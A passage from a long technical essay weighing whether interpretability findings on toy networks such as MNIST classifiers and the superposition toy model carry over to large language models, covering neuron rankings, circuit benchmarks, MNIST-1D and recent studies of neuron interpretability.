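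Defenders of small networks often compare them to the organisms that biologists study in place of people. *The Pea the Mouse and the LLM* calls them "the first proper laboratory of the field". If we train a small network on a logical formula, we can check whether it learns the formula's natural structure or a shortcut, and whether separate training runs produce the same mechanism. The essay concedes that some mechanisms in the largest models may never appear in small ones, but doesn't treat this as a reason to stop studying small ones. Greydanus gives the example of the Human Genome Project, whose leaders often relied on the genomes of yeast and flies as a guide to the human one.

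The comparison with biology has a weakness. Flies and people inherited many of their genes from common ancestors, so a biologist has good reason to expect a fly gene to have a human counterpart. An MNIST network and a language model share a training procedure and some arithmetic but no ancestry, so researchers have to check each time whether the large model has a counterpart to what they found in the small one.

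Nanda takes a position between these two. Nanda has trained toy language models with one to four layers for others to study, and expects enough of the lessons to carry over that the models are worth a lot of effort. But Nanda thinks it's a serious mistake to develop elegant theories about toy models without ever checking them in the real models they are supposed to explain. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep theories of how models work, but also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, instead of studying only toy problems and hoping somebody else will find a use for the methods.

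By the end of 2025, Nanda and colleagues no longer recommended toy models, or even GPT-2 small, for open-ended exploration, because they thought it was too easy to end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". They still saw room for good projects on toy models, but wanted each to have a convincing goal and a task that measured progress towards it. They judged such a task by whether success on it would change their minds about how close they were to the goal.

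Their own work on sparse autoencoders failed this test. For much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders could reproduce a model's activations from a few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement was. The team learned far more by trying the features on specific tasks, such as unlearning, where the results were mostly poor. They then gave this research a lower priority.

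### What a toy result can support

People who disagree about toy tasks are often defending different claims. The most modest claim is that the code is correct. A network like the two-neuron example is well suited to checking this, because we can work out its conductances by hand and compare them with the program's output. Passing the check doesn't rule out errors in parts the toy network lacks. For example, Molchanov and colleagues' gradient estimate became a poor guide when they placed their imaginary dial before the step that rescales each filter's output. A network without that step couldn't have revealed the problem.

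A single real success also shows that the method can work. The controls with random weights and random rankings matter because they help show whether a success is real. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution showed that a network's neurons can be used to work out the rule it learned, at least with a hint.

A failure on a toy task can support a stronger conclusion than a success. Gradient times activation gives both neurons in the two-neuron network a score of zero, although they produce the whole output. This disproves the claim that the score always divides a decision correctly, however often the method succeeds on large models. The failure doesn't show how often saturation occurs in large models.

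Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench* around this use of failure. They made artificial activations by adding together known features, so they could check what a sparse autoencoder finds against the right answer. They argue that a method that fails on data that perfectly fit its underlying assumption is unlikely to work on a real language model. They considered the usual toy experiments in this research, some with fewer than ten unrelated features, too small and unrealistic. Theirs has 16,384 features stored in activations of only 768 numbers. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one does, as "dog" requires "animal".

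None of the five kinds of autoencoder in the study recovered the features perfectly. One kind, which picks its features one at a time, reproduced the activations well but matched the true features poorly, because it used accidental overlaps between features to improve its score. A researcher working on a real language model would have seen only the good reproduction, because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

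The argument from failure requires the toy test to be easier than the real problem in every way that matters to the method. InterpBench may not meet this condition, because the unusually small gradients in its networks may have made a single-gradient method look worse than it would on an ordinary network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have some evidence that their test is realistic, since it reproduced several patterns already known from language models. For example, the autoencoders that find the best features aren't the ones that reproduce activations most accurately.

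A toy result can also suggest that the same phenomenon exists in larger networks, but it can't establish this alone. Researchers have shown that small networks can store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Many took this as the explanation for neurons in real networks that respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known examples. The toy networks showed that superposition is possible, but InceptionV1 could still have had a different problem. The evidence for subliminal learning is stronger because researchers observed it in both toy and real networks.

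A toy model and a larger model may show the same phenomenon for different reasons. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), Liu recommends closing the gap between the toy and the real model by changing one feature at a time. The network and the data can each be simple or complex, so there are intermediate steps. In a student project that Liu supervised, an image-generating network trained on CIFAR-10 behaved oddly, and so did a small network trained on points in a plane. It was unclear whether the reasons were the same, and a measure the student had developed on the small network didn't work on the large one. Liu suggested keeping the large network but training it on ten images, one from each class.

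If the behaviour changes along the way, we can see which step changed it. Feng and colleagues found that the loss just after pruning predicted the final result for a tiny LeNet but not for a 56-layer network. They needed such steps to explain the difference, because the two tests used different images as well as different networks.

Success on a toy task also can't show that a method will scale. Greydanus used a small artificial dataset to train a replacement for the ReLU activation function. On that dataset, it clearly beat ReLU and other standard choices. In convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its final test loss was about average, although it still lowered the training loss quickly at the start, which is what Greydanus had trained it to do.

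Results may not carry over even between language models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports tests of four interpretability techniques on 61 language models, each trained to have a known odd behaviour. The models covered three families of behaviour, two base models and seven training methods. How easily the techniques revealed a behaviour depended strongly on how the model had acquired it, even among models that showed the behaviour equally often. A training method that made one behaviour easy to find often didn't do so for another behaviour or in another base model. Testing a technique on just one of these models could therefore have given a very misleading impression of it.

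*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports tests of three interpretability tools on 110 pairs of language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each test used a mathematical map between two models' activations to transfer a tool made for one model to the other. Success depended on whether the data used to fit the map covered what the tool needed. But fitting such a map requires inputs that both models can process, and an MNIST classifier and a language model have none in common.

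In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five tiers for grading interpretation methods. The fourth tier includes tests with known right answers and trials on at least dozens of varied tasks, and the test setting must be realistic. The top tier requires the method to lead to a new experiment or intervention that succeeds.

One of their examples includes a control that would suit neuron rankings. A method had ranked genes and gene combinations by their connection with a heart disease. Biologists then reviewed the candidates, mixed with middle-ranked and random combinations, without knowing their ranks. Researchers could similarly ask people to judge descriptions of the top neurons mixed with descriptions of random ones.

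### How much should a pass change our minds?

To put the disagreement about MNIST into numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed methods would work on large models, and that a toy test passes 90% of those but also 60% of the methods that wouldn't work.

| | Would work at scale | Wouldn't work at scale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the toy test | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| Fails the toy test | 2 | 32 | 34 |

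Of the 66 methods that pass, 18 would work, or 27%. Of the 34 that fail, only 2 would, or 6%. A pass therefore raises the chance of success from 20% to 27%, and a failure lowers it to 6%. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is easiest to write with odds. If $W$ means that the method works at scale, then

$$\frac{P(W\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }W\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid W)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }W)}$$

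The last fraction contains everything that the pass tells us. Here it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 1.5 to 4. If both groups of methods pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and the test tells us nothing, however impressive a pass looks. The different opinions about MNIST amount to different guesses for these pass rates:

| Assumption | Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Chance of working after a pass | Chance of working after a failure |
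|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Good ideas always work on MNIST | 100% | 60% | 29% | 0% |
| Both groups pass equally often | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Many good ideas need a harder task | 50% | 60% | 17% | 24% |
| A toy task that few bad methods pass | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |

The fourth row is a version of the objection that good ideas fail on MNIST and bad ones pass. If that objection were right, passing a toy task would be weak evidence that a method won't work on larger models. All the percentages are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure because few people publish methods that failed on a toy task or try them at scale.

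A toy test can save work even when a pass is weak evidence. In the first example, 20 of the 100 methods work on large models, and 18 of those 20 passed the toy test. Trying only the 66 methods that passed would avoid about a third of the large-model experiments and miss a tenth of the useful methods, which is worthwhile if the toy test takes 15 seconds.

Selective reporting can make a pass almost useless as evidence. Suppose a researcher tries a method on five toy tasks, with the pass rates from the first example, and reports only one success. If the results are independent, even a bad method has a 99% chance of passing at least one task, so that report would raise the chance that the method works at scale from 20% to only 20.2%. Reporting all five results would be much more informative, though less so if the tasks are as similar as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A method that passes one of those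 for a bad reason will probably pass the other for the same reason.

### What changes in a large model

At least four differences between small and large networks could make a neuron ranking less useful.

Small and large models differ in the number of features per neuron. A digit reader with 200 hidden neurons has only ten classes to tell apart, while a language model has to handle an enormous number of subjects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their artificial activations, with about 21 features for each number in the activation vector, are as crowded as those of a 2-billion-parameter language model would be if it stored a billion features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that supports the answer "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the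 fourth Gospel. A single average importance score can't distinguish these uses. The paper also reports that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at the same moment, so a score for one decision may be easier to interpret than an average.

Redundancy could also make neurons in larger models hard to rank. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. Removing one neuron at a time could then give nearly all of them a score close to zero, as it does in the two-neuron network. Testing every pair is practical for 200 neurons, but a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and testing every larger group is even less practical.

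The calculations used to rank neurons are less reliable in deeper networks. A neuron in an early layer affects the output through many later layers, so a single gradient may be a poor guide to what happens if we remove that neuron. Amjad and colleagues found that rankings that combine several layers can also go badly wrong, even with only two hidden layers. In transformers, each layer's input is added to its output, so some information bypasses the neurons. The conductances in one layer of neurons therefore don't add up to the whole change in the output, although they do in a fully connected digit reader.

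The fourth difference is the breadth of the data. The 10,000 test images of MNIST represent the digits fairly well, and each class makes up about a tenth of them. No sample of text represents everything people might type into a language model. If a neuron matters in only one document out of 100,000, a sample of 10,000 documents has about a 90% chance of missing all such documents, and the neuron would then score zero.

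Breadth seems the most serious threat to rankings over a whole dataset. More computing power and better methods can reduce the effects of redundancy and depth, but no method can measure what a neuron does on text we haven't supplied. Even with unlimited data, the order of the neurons would depend on how much of each kind of text we included. Breadth matters much less for a ranking that explains one decision, because the input is fixed, so redundancy is probably the bigger problem there.

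*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) applies the point about data to recent research on large models. It responds to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the neurons of language models are easier to describe than most researchers thought. According to the post, this result depends entirely on which prompts and documents the paper used. Researchers want to understand these models largely because the models may behave unexpectedly in new situations, so an explanation should predict what happens there. A simple test is whether the explanation helps us predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would.

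testingthewaters would like to see results for several kinds of unusual text:

- sequences with an invented pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that a developer gave special weight in training
- prompts written to get around a model's safety training

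The post reports no experiments, so it raises a doubt about the findings but doesn't refute them. The doubt is reasonable. One finding was that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the average loss by only 2.9%, but that increase could be spread evenly over all texts or concentrated in a few unusual ones. The same problem can occur in a digit reader. 3Blue1Brown's network confidently classifies random noise as a "5", and a ranking calculated from digits might not identify the neurons responsible.

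### Harder small datasets

If MNIST is too easy, researchers could use a harder dataset that is still small. The reader who criticized *Omniscaling to MNIST* suggested Fashion-MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, and said modern hardware makes even the full ImageNet manageable. Fashion-MNIST is harder overall, but in Xiao and colleagues' tests, networks with a hidden layer beat linear classifiers by even less on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST.

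Greydanus designed MNIST-1D to fix this. Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers instead of an image of 784 pixels. To make each example, a program starts with one of ten short curves that look roughly like the digits 0 to 9. It adds padding, shifts the curve to a random position, changes its size, and adds noise and a slope. It then smooths the result and reduces it to 40 points. The standard version has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

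| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D with the 40 points shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Human expert | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

On MNIST-1D, the fully connected network is 36 percentage points more accurate than the linear classifier, so most of its accuracy above guessing depends on what the hidden neurons add. MNIST-1D is therefore a better test of whether a ranking finds the neurons that perform the nonlinear computation. The convolutional network may be better to study, since the fully connected network gets almost a third of the examples wrong.

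The last column shows how much each classifier depends on the order of the points. Shuffling them in the same way in every example makes no difference to the linear classifier or the fully connected network, but it lowers the convolutional network's score by 38 points, so its filters must be using the shape of the curve.

Because a program generates the data, a researcher can change the noise, the shifts or the number of points separately, much as Liu recommends. In a two-day investigation, Greydanus used this control to study "lottery tickets", which are small networks made by training a large one, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the rest to their starting values and training again. One such network, with 92% of its weights deleted, still did better than the full network when every example was reversed. Shuffling the points hurt its performance much more than reversing them did.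 The surviving weights in its first layer tended to be next to each other. Greydanus concluded that part of the network's advantage came from having learned which points are neighbours.

MNIST-1D is mainly useful for ruling out methods that work only when a task is almost linear. Its data is still narrow, with only ten classes and 40 numbers per example. The activation function trained on MNIST-1D had average performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

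*Omniscaling to MNIST* recommends TinyStories and SimpleStories, two collections of very simple stories, for small language models. A transformer trained on them has attention heads and connections that bypass its neurons, so it can reveal faults that a digit classifier can't, such as conductances that don't add up to the change in the output. But because the stories are so simple, a ranking method could do well on them and still miss neurons that a larger model needs for legal documents or computer code.

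## Have findings about neurons in small networks held in large models?

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. It is a good case for testing how well toy results apply to large models, because it changed how researchers study language models. A toy model made it convincing in 2022, and much of the field then moved away from studying individual neurons. In 2026, several groups returned to the neurons of large models and found them easier to work with than expected.

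### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published the toy model in 2022. Its input $x$ is a list of features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a smaller number of hidden values $h$, then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, with more weight on important features. Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features were active. When features were active most of the time, the network kept only the most important ones, one per hidden value. It kept more features than it had hidden values when features were rarely active, but it sometimes mixed them up. With two hidden values, it could store five features as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

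We can see why by working out the smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden value. One option is to store only the first feature ($h = x_1$) and always guess the average for the second. The other is to let them share, with $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network then reads a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second, which is exactly right unless both are active. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and its active values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected errors are

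$$\text{store one: } \frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad\qquad \text{share: } \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Sharing has four times the error of storing one feature when both are always active (0.333 against 0.083), but about a ninth of the error when each is active a tenth of the time (0.003 against 0.031). The errors are equal when each feature is active with probability $p = 4/7$.

The toy model therefore shows that superposition can help a network when the features are unrelated, as the researchers made them, and the hidden values have no activation function. Without an activation function, the hidden values aren't quite neurons. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained hidden ReLU neurons to compute absolute values, and these too came to respond to several features when features were rare.

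### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

The toy model seemed to explain polysemantic neurons, which researchers had already seen in real networks. The best-known one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata recalls that the prospects for interpreting neurons looked poor in 2023. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in the model it studied.

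If superposition was the cause, the natural remedy was to undo it with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder takes a vector of activations $x$ and computes a much longer list of features $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

It then rebuilds $x$ from $f$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the number of active features small. Researchers hope this will make each feature stand for one thing. They can rank these features with the same scores they use for neurons.

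The remedy has drawbacks. The autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly, which leaves part of the model's behaviour in an error term that nobody can interpret. One feature may split into several, or absorb part of another. Researchers also have to train a new autoencoder for every model, and often for each stage of a model's training.

Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition either, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, A and B, and one neuron outputs A + B while the other outputs A − B. Both neurons respond to both features, but the network has as many neurons as features. We can recover the features by combining the neurons differently, without looking for more features than neurons. Something like this may happen in AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness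 and Interpretability* presents evidence that AlexNet's principal components give more complete and more understandable explanations than its neurons do. A layer never has more principal components than neurons, so superposition isn't needed to explain that result.

### Circuits made of neurons

In a transformer, every token has a vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The neurons are in blocks called MLPs. In most recent models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate $g$ and a second sum $u$, and multiplies them:

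$$h = g\,\sigma(g)\,u$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Unlike a ReLU neuron, this neuron can have a negative activation. It adds $h$ times its fixed output vector to the residual stream.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether such neurons really make worse circuits than autoencoder features. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which it should prefer "have" to "has". Their measure $m$ was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the top neurons, replaced the others with their means and tested the result on 40 new pairs:

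$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{no neurons})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no neurons})}$$

Suppose the logit for "have" is 4 higher than the alternative's in the whole model, 3.6 higher with only the circuit, and no higher with every neuron set to its mean. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9. Arora and colleagues also tested removing only the circuit, which should do as much damage as removing every neuron. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, out of more than 458,000 at each position in the sentence. The attention heads kept working throughout, so these neurons don't do the task alone.

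Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output to the residual stream, where the output weights have already mixed all its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features until Arora and colleagues also changed the attribution method.

Their method, RelP, is a descendant of layer-wise relevance propagation. It works like this:

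1. Run the model normally and record every activation.
2. Freeze most of the nonlinear parts at their recorded values. These are the attention weights, the divisors that normalize the residual stream, and the factor $\sigma(g)$ in each neuron.
3. Compute the gradient of $m$ through this simplified model, halving it wherever two signals multiply each other.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation between the two sentences of a pair.

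Freezing $\sigma(g)$ replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, as relevance propagation does. Halving prevents the product from being counted twice. If $g = 3$, $u = 2$ and the frozen factor is 1, the neuron's activation is 6. Gradient times input gives 6 each to $g$ and $u$, and halving reduces these to 3 each, so they sum to the activation.

With RelP, circuits made of neurons needed to be about as large as circuits made of autoencoder features. RelP also takes one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients in the same tests takes ten. But RelP doesn't always solve the problem of saturation. Like relevance propagation, it can still give both neurons in the two-neuron network a score of zero.

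RelP also hasn't beaten conductance, because Arora and colleagues didn't test it. They call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to hidden neurons, but point out that recent benchmarks use two variants instead. One multiplies a neuron's total change by its average gradient as the input changes. The other changes only the neuron's activation and leaves the input alone. The difference matters in the two-neuron network:

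| Score | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Total (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | (⅔, ⅓) | 1 |
| Variant that changes the input | (⅔, ⅔) | 4/3 |
| Variant that changes one activation | (0, 0) | 0 |

RelP outperformed the second variant in ranking neurons.

To see whether neurons could reveal a chain of reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Because the 23 neurons were chosen by hand, the circuit looks tidier than it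 would with the full list. The experiments on single groups are better evidence, though one group had no effect on the top answer.

### What MIB measures

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, includes a test of how well attribution methods find circuits. A method ranks the connections in a model, and the test keeps different proportions $k$ of them. Each of the other connections carries the signal from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all circuit sizes:

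$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|\,1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\,\big|\;dk$$

Lower is better, and zero would mean that even the smallest circuits behave like the whole model on the task. Arora and colleagues report these averages for Llama 3.1 over five tasks, which include arithmetic and the sentences about Mary and John:

| Method | Average CMD |
|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching (one gradient), compared with a counterfactual | 0.08 |
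| Integrated gradients, changing the input | 0.10 |
| Edge attribution patching, compared with means | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, changing activations | 0.16 |
| Random ranking | 0.74 |

On average, RelP ties with a single ordinary gradient on MIB, although Arora and colleagues call it the best method there. It comes first alone on one task and ties for first on two others. The parts that MIB connects are attention heads and whole MLPs, so these results aren't about neurons.

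MIB helps show whether single gradients did poorly on InterpBench because the method is weak or because of how the networks were trained. On MIB, the single gradient does at least as well as integrated gradients in an ordinary large model. This suggests that the training was mostly responsible for the poor results on InterpBench, although the two benchmarks also score methods differently.

### Eight scores on a million prompts

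Most such studies begin with a task that a person has chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together over and over, whatever the task. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by

$$\text{score}_j = \left|\,h_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

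where $\hat{y}$ is the model's most probable next token. This is the absolute value of gradient times activation. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and divided the resulting graph into groups, which they call communities.

They tested each community on new prompts by setting neurons to zero at the final position, always keeping the few neurons that rank highly on more than a fifth of prompts. A community explains a prompt if removing it changes the next-token probabilities a lot, while removing the other neurons in the same layers changes them little. They also required that removing the community and the other neurons together seriously damage the predictions, since otherwise those layers wouldn't matter for that prompt.

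They compared eight scores by repeating the search with each on a million prompts, then measuring what share of 852,263 prompts the communities could explain. As a baseline, they took the communities found with the main score and shuffled their neurons within each layer.

| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top token's log probability | 9.94% |
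| The same, with standardized activations | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| *Shuffled communities* | *2.91%* |
| Activation × size of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

The best and worst kinds of score are the same as in Dhamdhere and colleagues' ablation test on an image classifier. The new test also sets neurons to zero, so it has the same bias towards gradient times activation. Shilov and colleagues didn't include conductance or RelP.

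The shuffled groups still consist of neurons picked by the best score, which helps explain why they do better than groups chosen by activation. Shuffling changes only which neurons are grouped together, so this baseline tests whether the grouping matters. The low results for activation suggest that it often picks neurons with little effect on the output.

Shilov and colleagues also checked their score against a set of layer-18 neurons that other researchers, using a different method, had found to carry out addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 known neurons for questions about weekdays.

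The main search used ten million prompts and explained 10.3% of new ones. A prompt counted as explained if a community accounted for the contribution of a single layer, so even these explanations are partial. When one community had to account for at least 12 layers, the share fell to 3.3%. The remaining prompts may rely on many neurons at once, or the search may have missed the right groups.

### A second look at the evidence for superposition

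Cammarata and one other person found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to feed into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

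Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on the network's architecture and the weak tools of the time. After architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training images, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. Versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. This result challenges the toy model's picture more directly, because in that picture a network with too little room should pack unrelated features together. Cammarata instead found that the smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

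A toy network whose features are unrelated by design can't reproduce this, because it has no broader category to use instead. I think this makes the toy model a weaker guide to image classifiers, though it isn't an error in the model.

For language models, Cammarata's figures are rougher. Neurons in these models can be negative as well as positive, so Cammarata counts the two signs of each neuron as separate "poles". Preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. These numbers depend on which activations are ignored as too weak and on what counts as one job. Many neurons that look polysemantic after training are examples of what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related patterns as training goes on. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy"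 came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tested parts of it on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They sorted each neuron's uses by the neurons that drive it and the neurons that use its output. Most neurons had either a single kind of use or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, since most random passages are unrelated to a given neuron's subject. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing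 the neuron, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron contributes at a single moment by reading its output vector with a tool called the J-lens. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the J-lens applies a Jacobian (a table of derivatives) to a vector, then uses the model's own final steps to turn the result into scores for words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

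That figure is consistent with the existence of polysemantic neurons. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel responds to two unrelated subjects but contributes a single concept each time. So the 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, and neither measures how many neurons a model needs.

### How many neurons does one token need?

Tigges and colleagues' model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which caused the 2.9% rise in average loss mentioned earlier. The strongest 320 differ from token to token, so this result doesn't show that 92% of the neurons could be deleted permanently.

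inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that these numbers all came from one model. Each layer of that model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought the share needed down to 12%.

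inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons fell with size while the number rose:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
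| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number rose. Larger models are therefore "cleaner" only if we measure by share. The number matters more to someone who wants to read through everything that contributed to one token, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read.

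It may also be an overestimate, because both studies chose neurons by activation strength, which was among the worst kinds of score in Shilov and colleagues' comparison. Choosing neurons by a score that uses gradients might preserve the loss with fewer of them.

It is still a long way from 286,000 neurons to the 200 in Arora and colleagues' circuits, and most of the difference comes from what each study tried to preserve:

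| Study | Neurons kept | The others become | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | about 200 for one task | their means | the preference between two verb forms |
| Shilov and colleagues | as few as 10 of 86,016 in six layers | zero | next-token probabilities, with other layers intact |
| Tigges and colleagues | 320 of 4,096 per layer | zero | average loss, with the shared expert intact |
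| inneratom-ai | 286,000 of about 1.3 million (Gemma 3 27B) | zero | average loss |

A neuron that makes the model expect some verb after "The secretaries near the cars" raises the logits of "have" and "has" equally. Its effect cancels out of the difference between the two logits, so Arora and colleagues' circuit can leave it out, but a circuit that had to reproduce the whole prediction would need it. Replacing neurons with their means also preserves any contribution they make equally to every sentence, whereas setting them to zero removes it.

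inneratom-ai's results therefore don't contradict Arora and colleagues. They don't refute the claim that 90% of poles have one main job either, since a model could need a great many neurons that are each easy to describe. inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately.

### Which lessons carried over?

Redundancy appears in large models much as it does in small ones. One of Shilov and colleagues' communities has six neurons that, after "an", promote words beginning with a vowel. Removing all six badly disrupted most predictions, whereas removing six random neurons had almost no effect. To see how the six work together, the researchers removed the other neurons in the same six layers, except for four that are nearly always important. They then tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts. The table gives the average divergence from the model's normal probabilities.

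| Neurons kept from the six | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and its best partner | 0.07 |
| The strongest alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest of the six neurons can produce most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it and keeping the other five changes almost nothing. The two-neuron network had the same pattern, since each neuron could reach the cap without the other. But not every community has this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

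The effect of the replacement value also held in large models. Dhawan found in the fruit-fly network that a score works best when it assumes the same replacement as the test. MIB replaces signals with counterfactual ones, and edge attribution patching had an average error there of 0.08 when it used counterfactuals and 0.15 when it used means. But the replacement doesn't always change how methods compare. When Arora and colleagues set neurons to zero instead of to their means, neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

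A neuron's effect can differ from what activates it, as Mozer and Smolensky's argument about outgoing weights implied. The automatic description of the "John" neuron, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. The neuron also adds "John" when its activation is negative, so sorting neurons from most positive to most negative activation would put it near the bottom when it has this effect.

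Some neurons in large models work by ruling answers out, as many did in the pruned digit reader. About a fifth of the neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues classified mainly lower the probability of a particular word. This proportion is approximate because a language model did the classifying. In one example, removing a pair of neurons raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%.

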